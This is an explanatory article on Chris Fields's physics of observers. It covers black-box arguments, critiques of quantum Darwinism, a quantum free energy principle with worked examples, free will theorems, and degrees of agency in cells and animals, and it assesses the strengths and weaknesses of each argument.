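# Chris Fields on agency, observers and the free energy principle

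## What problem about observers does Chris Fields set out to solve?

Chris Fields is an independent physicist and cognitive scientist who studies what a physical system must be like to observe anything. He uses the word "observer" for any physical system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary. With the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the biologist Michael Levin and others, he has restated the free energy principle, a general theory of how things maintain themselves over time, in terms of quantum information. That work grew out of a narrower question about how an observer picks an object out of a scene and can later recognize it as the same object.

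In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion*, a podcast conversation with Levin and the neuroscientist Mark Solms, Fields says he trained as a physicist, took his degree in philosophy and then worked on the Human Genome Project, so he calls himself a lapsed physicist, a lapsed philosopher and a lapsed molecular biologist. He says he then spent a long time doing no science, both in and out of the private sector. From 2010 he wrote a series of papers on observation, several of them without an institutional affiliation. By 2023, when he taught the online course transcribed in *Physics as Information Processing* (2023), by Fields, Aguirre and colleagues, he listed the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University as his affiliation.

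A much older influence dates from high school, when Fields read a preprint by the physicist John Wheeler with a diagram of the universe looking at itself. He tells Solms that most physicists would rather keep observers out of physics and describe everything from "the point of view of the eye of God".

A physicist who says "measure the position of the particle" assumes an experimenter who knows which thing is the particle and can find the same detector again tomorrow. Theories of perception often make a similar assumption, that the world is already divided into objects which a mind has to represent. Fields thinks both skip the hard part, which is explaining how an observer picks out an object and recognizes it later. He also thinks physics should include the observer because recording information takes energy, an idea he traces to Ludwig Boltzmann. Recording one bit takes at least *kT* ln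 2, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Classical physics could ignore so small an amount, but an observer who uses that energy is interacting with the thing observed.

### What finite observation cannot settle

In *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), Fields takes his model of observation from the cybernetics of the 1950s. A black box is a system that an observer knows only through a finite list of inputs and outputs. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, held that every real object is a black box when we ask how information comes out of it. In 1956 the computer scientist Edward Moore proved that no finite set of experiments can determine what goes on inside a black box.

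A box has one button and one lamp, and each press makes the lamp flash red or green. The box could be machine A, which has two internal states and alternates between the colours for ever. It could also be machine B, which alternates too but counts the presses and flashes only green from press 1,001 onward. An experimenter who stops after 1,000 presses gets the same record from either machine. One more press would distinguish them, but it would not rule out a machine that counts to 2,000 or a million before changing.

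Moore's proof relies on the fact that any finite table of inputs and outputs fits inside indefinitely many larger tables, each belonging to a possible machine with more internal states. Observation therefore sets a minimum for the hidden mechanism's complexity but no maximum, as Fields says in *Decompositional equivalence* (2014). The proof assumes that the experimenter hasn't been told how many internal states the box has. With a guaranteed maximum, enough testing could often identify the machine. The result is a version of the problem of induction, and Fields says that hypotheses about the box have the status Karl Popper gave to all scientific hypotheses: experiments can refute them but never establish them.

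Fields then goes further than Moore. An engineer with a box on her workbench assumes that it does not depend on her heartbeat or the phase of the moon. To know this, she would have to know that every state of the box is independent of those things. That requires information about the complete machine table, which, by Moore's theorem, she cannot obtain. So she cannot be certain where the box's boundary lies. Fields states this result as a "no-boundary theorem": "If the observable world contains a black box, it is a black box." He acknowledges that the proof works only because he does not assume separability, the condition that each of two systems has a state of its own.

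The argument shows that the engineer cannot prove from her records that the box is independent of the moon, even if it is. Fields mostly keeps to this conclusion and lets observers hypothesise separate objects "for all practical purposes". Elsewhere he draws the stronger conclusion that physics has no need to postulate external objects at all, an interpretation that does not follow from Moore's theorem. A corollary that matters more for his later work is that an observer who cannot access anything beyond the boundary has to bring its own standards of measurement, because the moving hand of a clock means nothing to a creature without memory or an internal sense of time.

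### Recognising the same thing twice

If observation does not present the world already divided into objects, the observer has to pick them out. Fields's example is a coffee cup. The observer identifies it by features treated as fixed, such as size, shape and colour, while other features, such as where it is and whether it is full, can vary. If every feature varied at once, the observer could not tell which thing had changed.

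The observer partly chooses which features to treat as fixed. Fields imagines an observer whose only instrument is an upright metre stick, which registers 1 when an object a metre tall touches it and 0 when an object of some other height does. The same string of ones and zeros could come from one object that switches between two states or from two objects that never change. Fields argues that a quantum superposition is the right notation for this ambiguity. A physicist could fairly object that ordinary probabilities already express this kind of ignorance. Superpositions also produce interference, and nothing in the metre-stick example does.

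When people come back into a room, they have to work out whether the things in it are the same ones they saw before. In *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (2014), Fields reviews how infants and adults do this. The simplest rule is that if a thing looks the same, it is the same. The rule fails when things change or have duplicates, and children of four and five already use an object's history to tell identical artefacts apart. But the observer did not see what happened while they were away, so they have to make up a history, which Fields calls a "fictive causal history", to connect the teddy bear on the floor with the one that was on the shelf last night.

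He uses this to explain a well-known bias toward seeing agency. Adults see agency, even malice, in geometric shapes that move in certain ways. Infants of six and a half months seem to treat a plain block as having a goal once they have watched it take several equally good routes around an obstacle. They are then surprised if it makes a needless detour, which does not surprise infants who haven't seen those routes. Children understand hidden mechanisms much later. Three-year-olds know that some toys need batteries, four-year-olds grasp that a wire can carry an effect, and remote controls start to make sense between four and five. On Fields's account, then, the only unseen cause a very young child can infer for an object's movement is an agent who put it there. Replacing that default with a mechanical explanation takes effort. He cites a finding that even professional physical scientists accept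 purposive explanations of nature more readily when they are short of time.

This account is a hypothesis based on other people's experiments, and Fields proposes tests for it. The usual explanation of the bias is that human ancestors lived among friends and rivals whose intentions mattered. Fields does not reject that explanation, but says it leaves open how the brain implements the bias and why it persists after infancy. The evidence he reviews supports the developmental timetable better than it supports his central claim, that the bias persists in adults because they re-identify objects.

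### Whether physics supplies the objects

Decoherence theory seems to imply that the sorting happens in the world, and that observers only read off the result. Quantum theory allows an object to be in a superposition of very different states, yet nobody sees a cup in two places. According to decoherence theory, this is because air and light constantly interact with the cup and become entangled with it, which makes interference between the alternatives undetectable in practice. Quantum Darwinism, a programme led by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, adds that the surroundings carry many copies of the information about the object. In *Environment as a Witness*, Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek say that observers learn about a system from the imprints it leaves on fragments of its environment, without touching the system itself. They call a property objective when many observers can find out what it is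 without prior knowledge of the system, and agree on it without prior agreement.

Fields criticized this in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism* (2010) and at more length in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* (2011). Suppose two graduate students each report a pointer reading of 5. Their agreement matters only if they read the same gauge, so they need to show that they did. Each has access only to her own portion of the light. If their name for the gauge refers to it regardless of what they believe about it, neither can show the other that her light carries information about that gauge. If the name abbreviates a description, they must show that what they observed fits the description exactly, down to its microscopic degrees of freedom, and no observation from a distance can show that. Interacting with the gauge directly to check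 would disturb it and spoil the copies of information carried by the light. In practice they assume a common object with a common boundary, but the definition forbids this prior agreement.

The Hamiltonian, the operator that governs how a quantum state changes over time, is the same for the universe as a whole however one divides the universe into systems. Fields calls this decompositional equivalence. The Hamiltonian therefore gives no reason to divide the universe into "cup and everything else" rather than "half the cup and everything else". Zurek had seen this difficulty himself, and Fields quotes him writing in 1998 that it is "far from clear how one can define systems" from the state space and Hamiltonian of everything.

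Others have raised similar objections. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) argues that, even in a simple two-dimensional case, the Hamiltonian alone permits more than one physically reasonable division into systems. *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014) calls the programme circular and notes that its proponents had not countered Fields's concern. *The Illusory Appeal of Decoherence in the Everettian Picture* (2016) agrees about the circularity but treats it as a reason to doubt that quantum states evolve without ever collapsing. Fields keeps that premise and gives up observer-independent objects instead, though the circularity argument alone does not establish which of the two should be rejected.

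The proponents concede part of this. *Quantum Darwinism*, a technical paper from the programme, says that a fixed division into subsystems is "fundamental" to its analysis, because if the division could be redrawn freely, every case of decoherence would count as redundant copying. *Uniqueness of the Observable Leaving Redundant Imprints in the Environment* (2020) partly addresses the problem by proving that, within a particular subset of the possible partitions, only one observable of the system leaves redundant imprints, but the subset must still be chosen. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025) reports the predicted pattern of copying in a laboratory experiment, where the experimenters knew which part was the system. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet connected the theory with the practice of observing.

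So Fields's objection succeeds against the claim to derive the classical world from quantum theory with nothing added. It does not undermine the conditional result that, *given* a division, the environment spreads some kinds of information and not others. Physicists still disagree about where the division comes from. *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (2026) cites both an attempt to find locality in the spectrum of the Hamiltonian and an argument that three-dimensional space cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure.

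### Symbols and side effects

The same difficulty arises in the study of minds. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine could mean anything beyond what people interpret them to mean. Fields's *Equivalence of the Symbol Grounding and Quantum System Identification Problems* (2014) argues that this is the same problem as working out which physical system a recorded measurement describes.

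Each problem depends on the other. Grounding the phrase "that voltmeter" means tying it to a physical thing, and if every physical thing is a quantum system, that requires identifying a quantum system. Identifying a quantum system requires comparing records made at different times, and those records are symbols, which are useful only if they already mean something. Fields then applies Moore's result that no finite run of outputs identifies the machine that produced it. A finite run of measurement outcomes is like the output of a finite machine, so neither problem can be solved by finite means.

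The argument looks valid, but a critic can reject either of its two premises. The first is quantum theory without collapse, or at least some theory that satisfies decompositional equivalence. The second is that a symbol has a ground only if somebody could, in principle, identify that ground; otherwise, Fields says, the claim that it has one is "effectively empty". Many philosophers of language would reject the second premise. On causal theories of reference, people used "water" to refer to H₂O for centuries before anyone could have identified it as H₂O. Fields himself allows that pointing at a voltmeter works for all practical purposes. *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025) reaches a comparable limit without quantum theory. It defines grounding as the compression of data, which is just as open to dispute, and proves that almost all possible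 "worlds" are incompressible.

The frame problem comes from early artificial intelligence. When a robot moves a cup, it has to work out what else has changed and what it can safely assume has stayed the same. In a closed world with a finite list of objects and properties, it can check them all. Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, consider a finite agent in an open environment larger than itself. The agent observes one part of the environment and never sees the rest, but the unseen part affects what it will observe next. Re-identifying an object is a special case of the frame problem, because to know that this is the cup it left an hour ago, the agent has to know that nothing done elsewhere in the meantime has altered or replaced the cup.

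They claim that this problem is equivalent to the halting problem, Alan Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no general procedure can answer. An agent that cannot deduce the next state of itself and its environment does not know the overall program or its input, so it cannot build a device that decides whether that program halts. Conversely, if no such device exists, the agent cannot even rule out that its own next state will be a halting state, so it cannot predict that state.

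Both steps look weaker than the word "theorem" suggests. Turing's result holds for programs and inputs that one knows completely, and ignorance of the program is a different obstacle. If one has the whole program and its whole current state, one can find the next step by running the program for one step. Dietrich and Fields also offer a version based on Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can determine what function an arbitrary program computes. That version is sounder but shows less, because it only rules out a test that would recognise every program able to solve the frame problem and leaves open whether such a program exists.

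The part of the argument that still holds is about information and doesn't depend on the halting problem. A finite agent that cannot see everything cannot guarantee that it has listed every side effect of its actions. The paper extends this to quantum agents, which learn nothing about entanglement within the environment from their exchanges with it. Practical solutions, for people as much as for robots, are therefore rules of thumb that can fail without warning. Dietrich and Fields give climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples.

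### The free energy principle in its ordinary form

According to these arguments, an observer behind a boundary has only its readings and its expectations. Friston's free energy principle starts from the same position. Its classical version uses the Markov blanket, an idea borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Markov blanket is a set of states that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane. The surroundings affect the interior only through the membrane, so someone who knew the membrane's exact state would learn nothing more about the interior by looking outside.

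The system needs some way to judge how well its expectations fit its readings. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that its model gives to a reading, so an unlikely reading has a high surprisal. Computing it means adding up every hidden cause that could have produced the reading, which is hopeless for a rich model. *Variational free energy* is a substitute that the system can compute from its current beliefs. Write *o* for the reading, *s* for the hidden state, *p* for the model and *q* for the beliefs:

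*F* = Σ *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*o*, *s*)]

Free energy equals surprisal plus a term that measures how far the beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give. That term is never negative, so free energy is never below surprisal, and the two are equal when the beliefs match Bayes' rule exactly.

Suppose a small creature's food is either near or far, and its model gives each a prior probability of 0.5. A chemical sensor fires with probability 0.8 if the food is near and 0.2 if it is far. The sensor fires. The total probability of that reading is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the creature ignores the reading and keeps its beliefs at 0.5 and 0.5, its free energy is

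0.5 ln (0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1) = 0.916 nats.

If it moves to 0.8 for near and 0.2 for far, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy is

0.8 ln (0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln (0.2/0.1) = 0.693 nats.

The gap of 0.223 has closed, so the creature cannot lower its free energy any further by changing its beliefs. It would need a different reading. If it swam to a place where it got a reading to which its model gave a probability of 0.9, the surprisal would be 0.105. In active inference, perception reduces free energy by changing beliefs to fit the readings, and action reduces it by obtaining readings that fit the model.

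Friston claims that anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves *as if* it were doing this. In his lectures, Fields calls the underlying idea, that a system persists by keeping its boundary intact, a tautology, though a very productive one. He takes the principle to mean that all systems are "agents that are doing science all the time", as Fields and colleagues transcribe it. But the classical version needs somebody to specify which states make up the blanket, the same question Fields had been raising about quantum Darwinism. Fields told Solms on the Thoughtforms Life podcast that Friston's group works with classical statistical physics, while he and his colleagues were trying to understand the principle through quantum theory. In the quantum version, the blanket becomes a holographic screen, an array of bits that each side writes and reads.

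## How does his physics make any bounded system an observer and an agent?

In *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) divide an isolated world, U, into two parts, A and B. A could be a bacterium and B everything else. The theory is scale-free because they don't assume that either part has a particular size or even a position in space. The Hamiltonian of U is then the sum of a term internal to A, a term internal to B and a term for the interaction between them, Hᴀʙ.

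They then require A and B to be separable, meaning not entangled. If they were entangled, neither would have a state of its own, and it would make no sense to say that one had observed the other. Interactions usually produce entanglement, so A and B can be separable only approximately, for a short time and while the interaction between them is weak compared with the interactions within each. The theory counts any system on either side of such a division as an observer.

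### An interaction as a list of questions

Under these conditions they write the interaction as

Hᴀʙ = βᵏ kʙ Tᵏ Σᵢ αᵢᵏ Mᵢᵏ

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N. The superscript k is either A or B, because each side can describe the interaction in its own terms. Each M is an operator with two possible results, +1 and −1, so it represents a yes-or-no question. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they divide the exchanged energy among the questions. T is the temperature of the side in question, kʙ is Boltzmann's constant, and β is a number no smaller than ln 2 that rises as that side uses energy less efficiently. The factor in front of the sum ensures that each recorded bit costs at least the minimum energy.

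The N questions commute, so A gets the same answers whatever order it asks them in. In *The physical meaning of the holographic principle*, Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò (2022) describe one cycle of the interaction in four steps. B sets N qubits (quantum systems with two possible readings), A reads them, A sets them again, and B reads them. A's actions are therefore B's sensations, and vice versa. The qubits, which together make up the holographic screen, are a device for describing the interaction and belong to neither side.

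The name comes from the study of black holes. In 1993 the physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a closed surface can represent everything that happens inside it. Fields and his co-authors keep the part about communication, which is that two finite, separable systems can exchange at most N bits per cycle. This follows directly from how they wrote the interaction, and they call the result "shockingly obvious". It is weaker than 't Hooft's proposal because it doesn't limit what is inside either system. For example, a one-digit display on a safe limits how much each reading reveals, but not what the safe contains.

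### Reading an eight-bit screen

A has to read each qubit along some axis. If B sets a qubit to "up" and A reads it along the same axis, A gets "up" every time. If A's axis is tilted 60 degrees from B's, A gets "up" three times in four, and at 90 degrees, half the time. The mismatch looks like ordinary noise to A.

An axis is the simplest quantum reference frame, or QRF. More familiar examples are clocks, metre sticks and the Earth's magnetic field. A metre stick is useless to an observer that can't compare lengths internally, so Fields treats every QRF as a computation that the observer's internal dynamics performs on some of the bits. No finite description can fully capture a QRF, because the physical system that does the computing has quantum phase information that no string of bits can record.

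Suppose the screen has eight qubits, and so 256 possible states, and currently reads 10110011. A uses one QRF to read bits 1 to 3 and identifies the pattern 101 as "the cup". It uses another to read bits 4 and 5 as the pointer, the part that varies, where 00 means empty, 01 a third full, 10 two-thirds full and 11 full. A does not read bits 6 to 8. So A sees a cup that is two-thirds full. If the screen changes to 10101011, A sees the same cup, now a third full. Each of these observations covers eight states of the screen, because the three unread bits could have any values.

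Another observer, with different QRFs, reads the same two strings but identifies its object by the pattern 100 in bits 4 to 6. That object is present in the first string but not in the second, where those bits read 010. This observer sees an object disappear where the first observer saw a cup lose some coffee, and both descriptions are consistent with what is on the screen.

The example leaves out memory. To notice that the level has dropped, A must keep a record of the earlier reading, and in the theory classical information can exist only on the screen. Some of the last three bits would therefore hold A's records, where B could disturb them, and others would only supply energy. With a fixed number of bits, A can see more of its surroundings only by remembering less or having less energy to work with.

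### Where prediction error comes in

The screen plays the role of the Markov blanket, with the bits A reads as its sensory states and the bits A sets as its active states. The match is inexact because inside and outside can be correlated across a Markov blanket, which lets the inside carry information about the outside, whereas two systems in a separable pure state have no correlation. In the quantum version, any information A has about B must therefore lie in the records on the screen and in how A processes them.

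The definition of free energy changes too. Fields and colleagues write down quantum counterparts of surprisal and its upper bound, but concede that neither is strictly well-defined in their setting, because the theory does not constrain the full states of A and B. They instead use a prediction error, the distance between A's model of how a group of bits changes and how those bits actually change. If A expects the cup to go from two-thirds to a third full nine times in ten, and it does so six times in ten, one common measure of distance gives an error of 0.3. Their quantum free energy principle is that a system will act to minimise this error for every QRF it can use. They do not derive this new formulation from the interaction Hamiltonian, but support it with an argument about unitarity.

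Some of A's errors come from insufficient learning, and others occur because B divides up the screen differently than A does. If B sets bits 4 and 5 by a rule that also involves bit 6, which A does not read, A will see the level in the cup change for no reason it can discover. Fields treats this as a failure to solve the frame problem.

So far the example could be classical. Contextuality enters when A has two pointer QRFs that do not commute, such as one for position and one for momentum. A can switch between them while identifying the object by the same bits, but no single table of joint probabilities covers both sets of results. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker gave the standard proof that quantum results can depend on context. Measuring the square of a spin-1 particle's spin along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0. Each direction belongs to many such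 triples, and Kochen and Specker found a finite set of directions to which nobody can assign 1s and 0s in advance without breaking this rule for some triple.

An observer that switches contexts therefore faces errors that more practice in one context will not remove. In Fields and colleagues' account, it minimises the error for each QRF separately. They add that switching can lead to far better models, as quantum technology has shown. But they group the effect of switching with hidden-bit errors. A classical machine with a hidden register can also give results that shift with context, so a shift in the statistics does not show that an observer has encountered anything quantum.

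### Perfect prediction and the end of the observer

Unitarity is the rule that an isolated quantum system conserves information as it evolves. Fields and colleagues claim that their version of the free energy principle is asymptotically equivalent to it, meaning that the two agree as time goes to infinity. They first suppose that A has learned everything it can, leaving only noise, which A can remove only by aligning its QRFs with B's. But B's QRFs contain quantum information that no finite description captures, so only an identical QRF could predict them perfectly. By the no-cloning theorem, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so A cannot have such a QRF and stay separate from B. Perfect prediction would thus entangle the two. Unitary evolution also drives isolated systems toward entanglement, they say, so the two principles coincide. They give the example of a photon, which stops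 being a distinct thing when an atom absorbs it.

If Fields and colleagues are right, the free energy principle means something different in its quantum version. In Friston's classical version, a thing that minimises free energy stays distinct from its surroundings. In the quantum version, it would lose that distinctness if it minimised free energy completely, so an organism lasts only as long as its predictions are imperfect. Fields and colleagues acknowledge the difference and attribute it to the classical version's use of space to keep systems apart.

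The equivalence itself is doubtful, because two principles can lead to the same end state without being equivalent. A matching QRF doesn't guarantee entanglement either, since a laboratory can prepare two atoms in the same known state without entangling them. In their work on the holographic principle, Fields and colleagues add a further condition, that A's and B's clocks run in step so that each rewrites the other's memory on every cycle. The limit is also a problem, because Fields and colleagues allow only systems with finitely many independent states, and an isolated system of that kind never settles down. By the quantum recurrence theorem, it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting state, so a pair that began separable will at some point be nearly separable again. Large interacting systems do typically spend most of their time highly entangled, but this doesn't show that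 every quantum system *must* obey the free energy principle.

### From observer to agent

Fields adds free choice to turn an observer into an agent. He, Glazebrook and Marcianò say that A chooses freely if the bits on the screen do not determine which QRFs it uses. They argue that separability already requires this. The bits have no values for A until it has picked an axis, so they cannot determine which axis it picks. If B's choice determined A's in some other way, the two would share quantum information and would not be separable.

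This freedom is modest. A wind-up clock in a sealed case has it, since the bits that reach the case don't determine when the clock strikes, but nobody thinks the clock chooses the time. Under the slightly stricter 2022 definition, a "nontrivial" agent is a system whose internal dynamics breaks the swap symmetry of its screen, while a "trivial" agent, such as an inert object, treats the screen as a whole.

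The symmetry is ambiguous. If it means only that A can read the bits in any order, then grouping them into a cup and a pointer does not break it. If it means that A could exchange any two bits without changing the energy, it holds only when all the weights α are equal, and then the 256 strings in the example have only nine different energies. Fields and colleagues say that such an exchange only moves the zero point of the energy scale, which nobody can detect. They also say that the symmetry breaking is functional, not physical. If so, an agent is just a system that treats some of its boundary bits differently from others. By their own account, B cannot tell from the screen whether A does this, so B could never establish that A is an agent.

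Fields turns to the free will theorem for a stronger kind of freedom. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published the theorem in 2006 and strengthened it in 2009. It concerns freedom from the past light cone, which is the set of all events that could have influenced something through signals no faster than light. In the theorem's setup, two experimenters who are far apart each hold one of a pair of entangled spin-one particles. One picks three perpendicular directions to measure, and the other picks one. If the single direction is among the three, both experimenters get the same result for it.

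Suppose the past fixed the result of measuring each particle. Neither result could depend on the distant experimenter's choice, because no signal could arrive in time. Each particle would therefore need a preset result for every direction, and these results would have to satisfy the rule for every triple, which Kochen and Specker had proved impossible. Hence, if the past does not fix the experimenters' choices, it does not fix the particles' results either. Fields sums this up in the interview *The Physics of Free Will* as "If anything has free will, everything does." In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) combine the theorem with the free energy principle to argue that all complex systems that persist through time are Bayesian agents.

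Fields's summary goes further than the proof, which is about spin-one particles in a particular experiment. Extending it to bacteria and rocks takes another argument. He also says in the interview that the later paper shows that everything has free will under any reasonable notion of observation, but that paper still assumes that the experimenters choose freely. Someone who thinks the past also fixes the experimenters' choices, a position physicists call superdeterminism, can accept the theorem and deny its conclusion. Fields and his co-authors allow that one can read unitarity itself as a form of superdeterminism, since the state of the whole world fixes its later states. They consider this compatible with local free choice, and it is, if freedom means only that the screen does not determine A's choice. That reading is much harder to reconcile with the premise that Conway and Kochen need.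 Their proof also depends on light cones and distant experimenters, whereas Fields's formalism begins without space.

### Hoffman's conscious agents

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman arrived at a similar structure starting from perception. In the model he developed with Chetan Prakash, a conscious agent has a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions, and three probabilistic rules. One turns the state of the world into an experience, another turns the experience into a choice of action, and the third turns the action into a change in the world. If the world is itself a conscious agent, then each agent's actions are the other's perceptions, and agents can form networks.

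In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding* (2017), Fields, Hoffman and colleagues compared this model with two black boxes exchanging signals and with two systems separated by a Markov blanket. In all three, each party sees only what appears on the boundary. Hoffman compares this boundary to a computer screen, where icons let people use the machine without seeing its circuitry. Fields says in the interview that Hoffman's interface, Friston's blanket and the holographic screen are essentially the same idea, and that the physics adds a finite capacity.

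The models describe the same pattern of exchanges, but Hoffman's starts with experiences and Fields's starts with quantum states. This shared structure does not show that quantum systems have experiences. The 2017 paper's reason for thinking they do is that an agent that decides for itself must have some awareness of consequences. But a satnav compares routes by their consequences, presumably without being aware of them, so this step needs more support than the paper gives it.

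The "eigenforms" of the title come from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who used the word for an observation that stays the same under some repeated action, as a cup stays a cup while someone handles it carefully. Fields and colleagues propose that these stable observations carry information about an agent's chances of continuing to perceive and act, and none about an independent world. They also suggest that space is an error-correcting code. A receiver with three copies of a bit can repair one mistake, by reading 110 as 111, and they connect this with the three dimensions of space. Five copies would repair more mistakes, but they settle on three by assuming that organisms economise. In a commentary published with the paper, Eric Dietrich objected that Fields and colleagues had not derived any experiments from the theory, which they had themselves said still needed sharper predictions.

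### Blankets in practice

Most published objections concern the classical principle. In 2021 Vicente Raja and colleagues complained that a theorist can put a Markov blanket around almost any system after the fact, which makes claims about blankets hard to refute. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found in 2022 that a thin boundary does not generally screen the inside from the outside. Defenders replied that a blanket can be expected to have some thickness where parts interact only with their neighbours.

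*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports a direct test in a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots that grow and divide. The spots persist and have visible edges, so they ought to be good candidates for having Markov blankets. The flow of chemicals across the edge accounted for about 38% of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but when nonlinear dependence was included, conditioning on the flow increased the apparent dependence. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge removed only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. A thicker blanket might still screen the inside from the outside, and variational free energy remains an upper bound on surprisal whether or not the screening is exact. But a thing can evidently hold together and have a clear edge without that edge being a Markov blanket.

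*The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) defines a holographic screen as a boundary that encodes everything one system can find out about the other, and infers from this definition that the screen works as a Markov blanket. A holographic screen therefore could never fail a test for being a Markov blanket. The empirical question is whether a given spot or cell is separable from its surroundings along a given cut, which doesn't follow from the definition.

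### Does the principle confuse a model with the world?

Critics also accuse Friston and his followers of committing the map–territory fallacy. A scientist can describe a falling stone with an equation without supposing that the stone solves it. Likewise, critics say, a scientist can describe a cell as inferring the causes of its sensations without the cell inferring anything.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the theory distinguishes two models. One is the scientist's model of the cell. The other is in the cell, whose internal states vary with outside conditions in such a way that they can serve as estimates of them. They therefore describe the principle as a scientist's map of things that themselves behave like maps. They argue that anything that estimates a probability distribution is performing Bayesian inference by mathematical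 definition, whether or not one likes the word "belief". They also argue that the principle is equivalent to the method of maximum entropy, which picks the least committed probabilities consistent with what one knows, and that it therefore gives the best available model of such a system.

This answers the accusation of simple confusion by requiring very little for something to count as inference. Ramstead and colleagues accept that any two coupled things model each other in a "very trivial sense". In this sense, the level of a lake is an estimate of recent rainfall. The critics can accept this and still ask whether the cell does anything that the lake does not. That question is a bigger problem for Fields than for Friston, because Fields drops the "as if" when he says that all systems are agents doing science.

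### What the quantum version repairs

The quantum version removes some difficulties. It doesn't need a background space or randomness built into the world. Because its systems have finitely many states, it also avoids certain quantities that become ill-defined in the classical theory when a probability distribution is extremely narrow. It also makes explicit that an observer leaves part of its own boundary unread. There appears to be little published criticism of this version specifically, so other researchers have yet to test several of its steps in print, including the form of the Hamiltonian. With eight independent qubits, eight weights and an overall scale fix all 256 energy levels, whereas a general interaction could have 256 unrelated levels.

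The theory still assumes the cut between A and B. Fields's own complaint about quantum Darwinism applies here, since the Hamiltonian of U does not favour one cut over another. He says in the interview that whether a system is entangled depends on how one describes it, a point he credits to a 2001 paper by the physicist Paolo Zanardi. Whether A is separable from B, and so whether A is an observer at all, therefore also depends on the description. The 2017 paper acknowledges that only a theorist with a "god's eye" perspective can say where the boundary lies, and Fields wanted physics to do without that perspective.

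Fields can reply that he claimed only that the same physics applies to any cut that meets the separability condition, not that the cut was objective. On that reading, the theory describes what an observer would have to be like but doesn't determine which things in the world are observers.

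## What separates a cell or an animal from a rock?

If every bounded thing is an agent, we learn nothing about a dog by calling it an agent. Fields and Levin reply that agency comes in degrees. Everything has mass, and the word "mass" is still useful because people can weigh things. But that comparison works only if someone can say how much agency a thing has.

In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) put magnets, biochemical networks, bacteria, moths and humans on one continuum, because they see no point in evolution at which something entirely new separates one from the next. A system's place on it depends on how much of its past it retains, how far its concerns reach in space and time (which Levin calls its cognitive light cone), and which "spaces" it can navigate.

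A space here is any set of states with some measure of how alike they are. Positions in a room form a space, and so do the possible patterns of gene activity in a cell or the possible shapes of a body. A goal is a state that the system returns to after a disturbance, and a more intelligent system has more ways of getting there. In newts, for example, several cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. When biologists made the cells larger, fewer joined, and at the largest size a single cell bent round on itself to make a tubule of the same diameter.

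Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes estimating a system's intelligence by whether it can get past a local optimum, a place from which every small step seems to make things worse. A dog separated from its food by a fence has to walk away from the food to get around the fence. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first hollow, even if the valley floor is just beyond a low ridge.

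The test gives a sensible answer for rocks, but Fields and Levin suggest only that researchers could develop it into a formal IQ for each space. The observer also picks the goal, and if someone decides that the rock was aiming for the nearest hollow, the rock never fails. An experimenter can avoid this by naming the goal first, then disturbing the system and counting how often it recovers. This would measure competence within one space, but it wouldn't show whether a worm that regrows its head is more or less competent than a bee that finds its hive.

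Fields and Levin think several observers can describe a system's goals differently and equally usefully, and that anyone's estimate of a system's intelligence also reflects their own. They reject Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one explains its behaviour. Their account is therefore closer to a set of judgements about separate abilities than to a single objective measurement.

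### Awareness without neurons

In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021) apply the holographic screen to minds. They keep the two assumptions behind it, finitely many states and separability, and assume nothing about neurons. They use "consciousness" to mean the capacity to have some experience, however simple. They set aside the "hard problem", why physical processes should involve experience at all, as intuitions to overcome.

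They draw eighteen predictions from this, and the most interesting ones concern limits on what simple creatures are aware of. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It switches between swimming and tumbling depending on how much of its CheY protein carries a phosphate group, compared with a default level that is one of its QRFs. Its body has a front and a back, but it has no known way to compare its headings before and after a tumble. So, on this account, it moves in three dimensions but doesn't experience space as three-dimensional. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts other microbes in swarms, but it appears to detect its prey and the edible remains with separate systems that don't communicate. If so, it would have no way to connect killing its prey with the food this produces.

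Lasting records can exist only on a boundary, so a creature with a single boundary has to keep its memories on the outside, much as an ant leaves a trail. To have private memories, it needs an internal boundary with parts on either side that signal to each other. This signaling loop gives it positive integrated information, or Φ. In integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, Φ measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Fields and colleagues therefore expect creatures with more internal compartments to have more complex experience, whether or not they have neurons.

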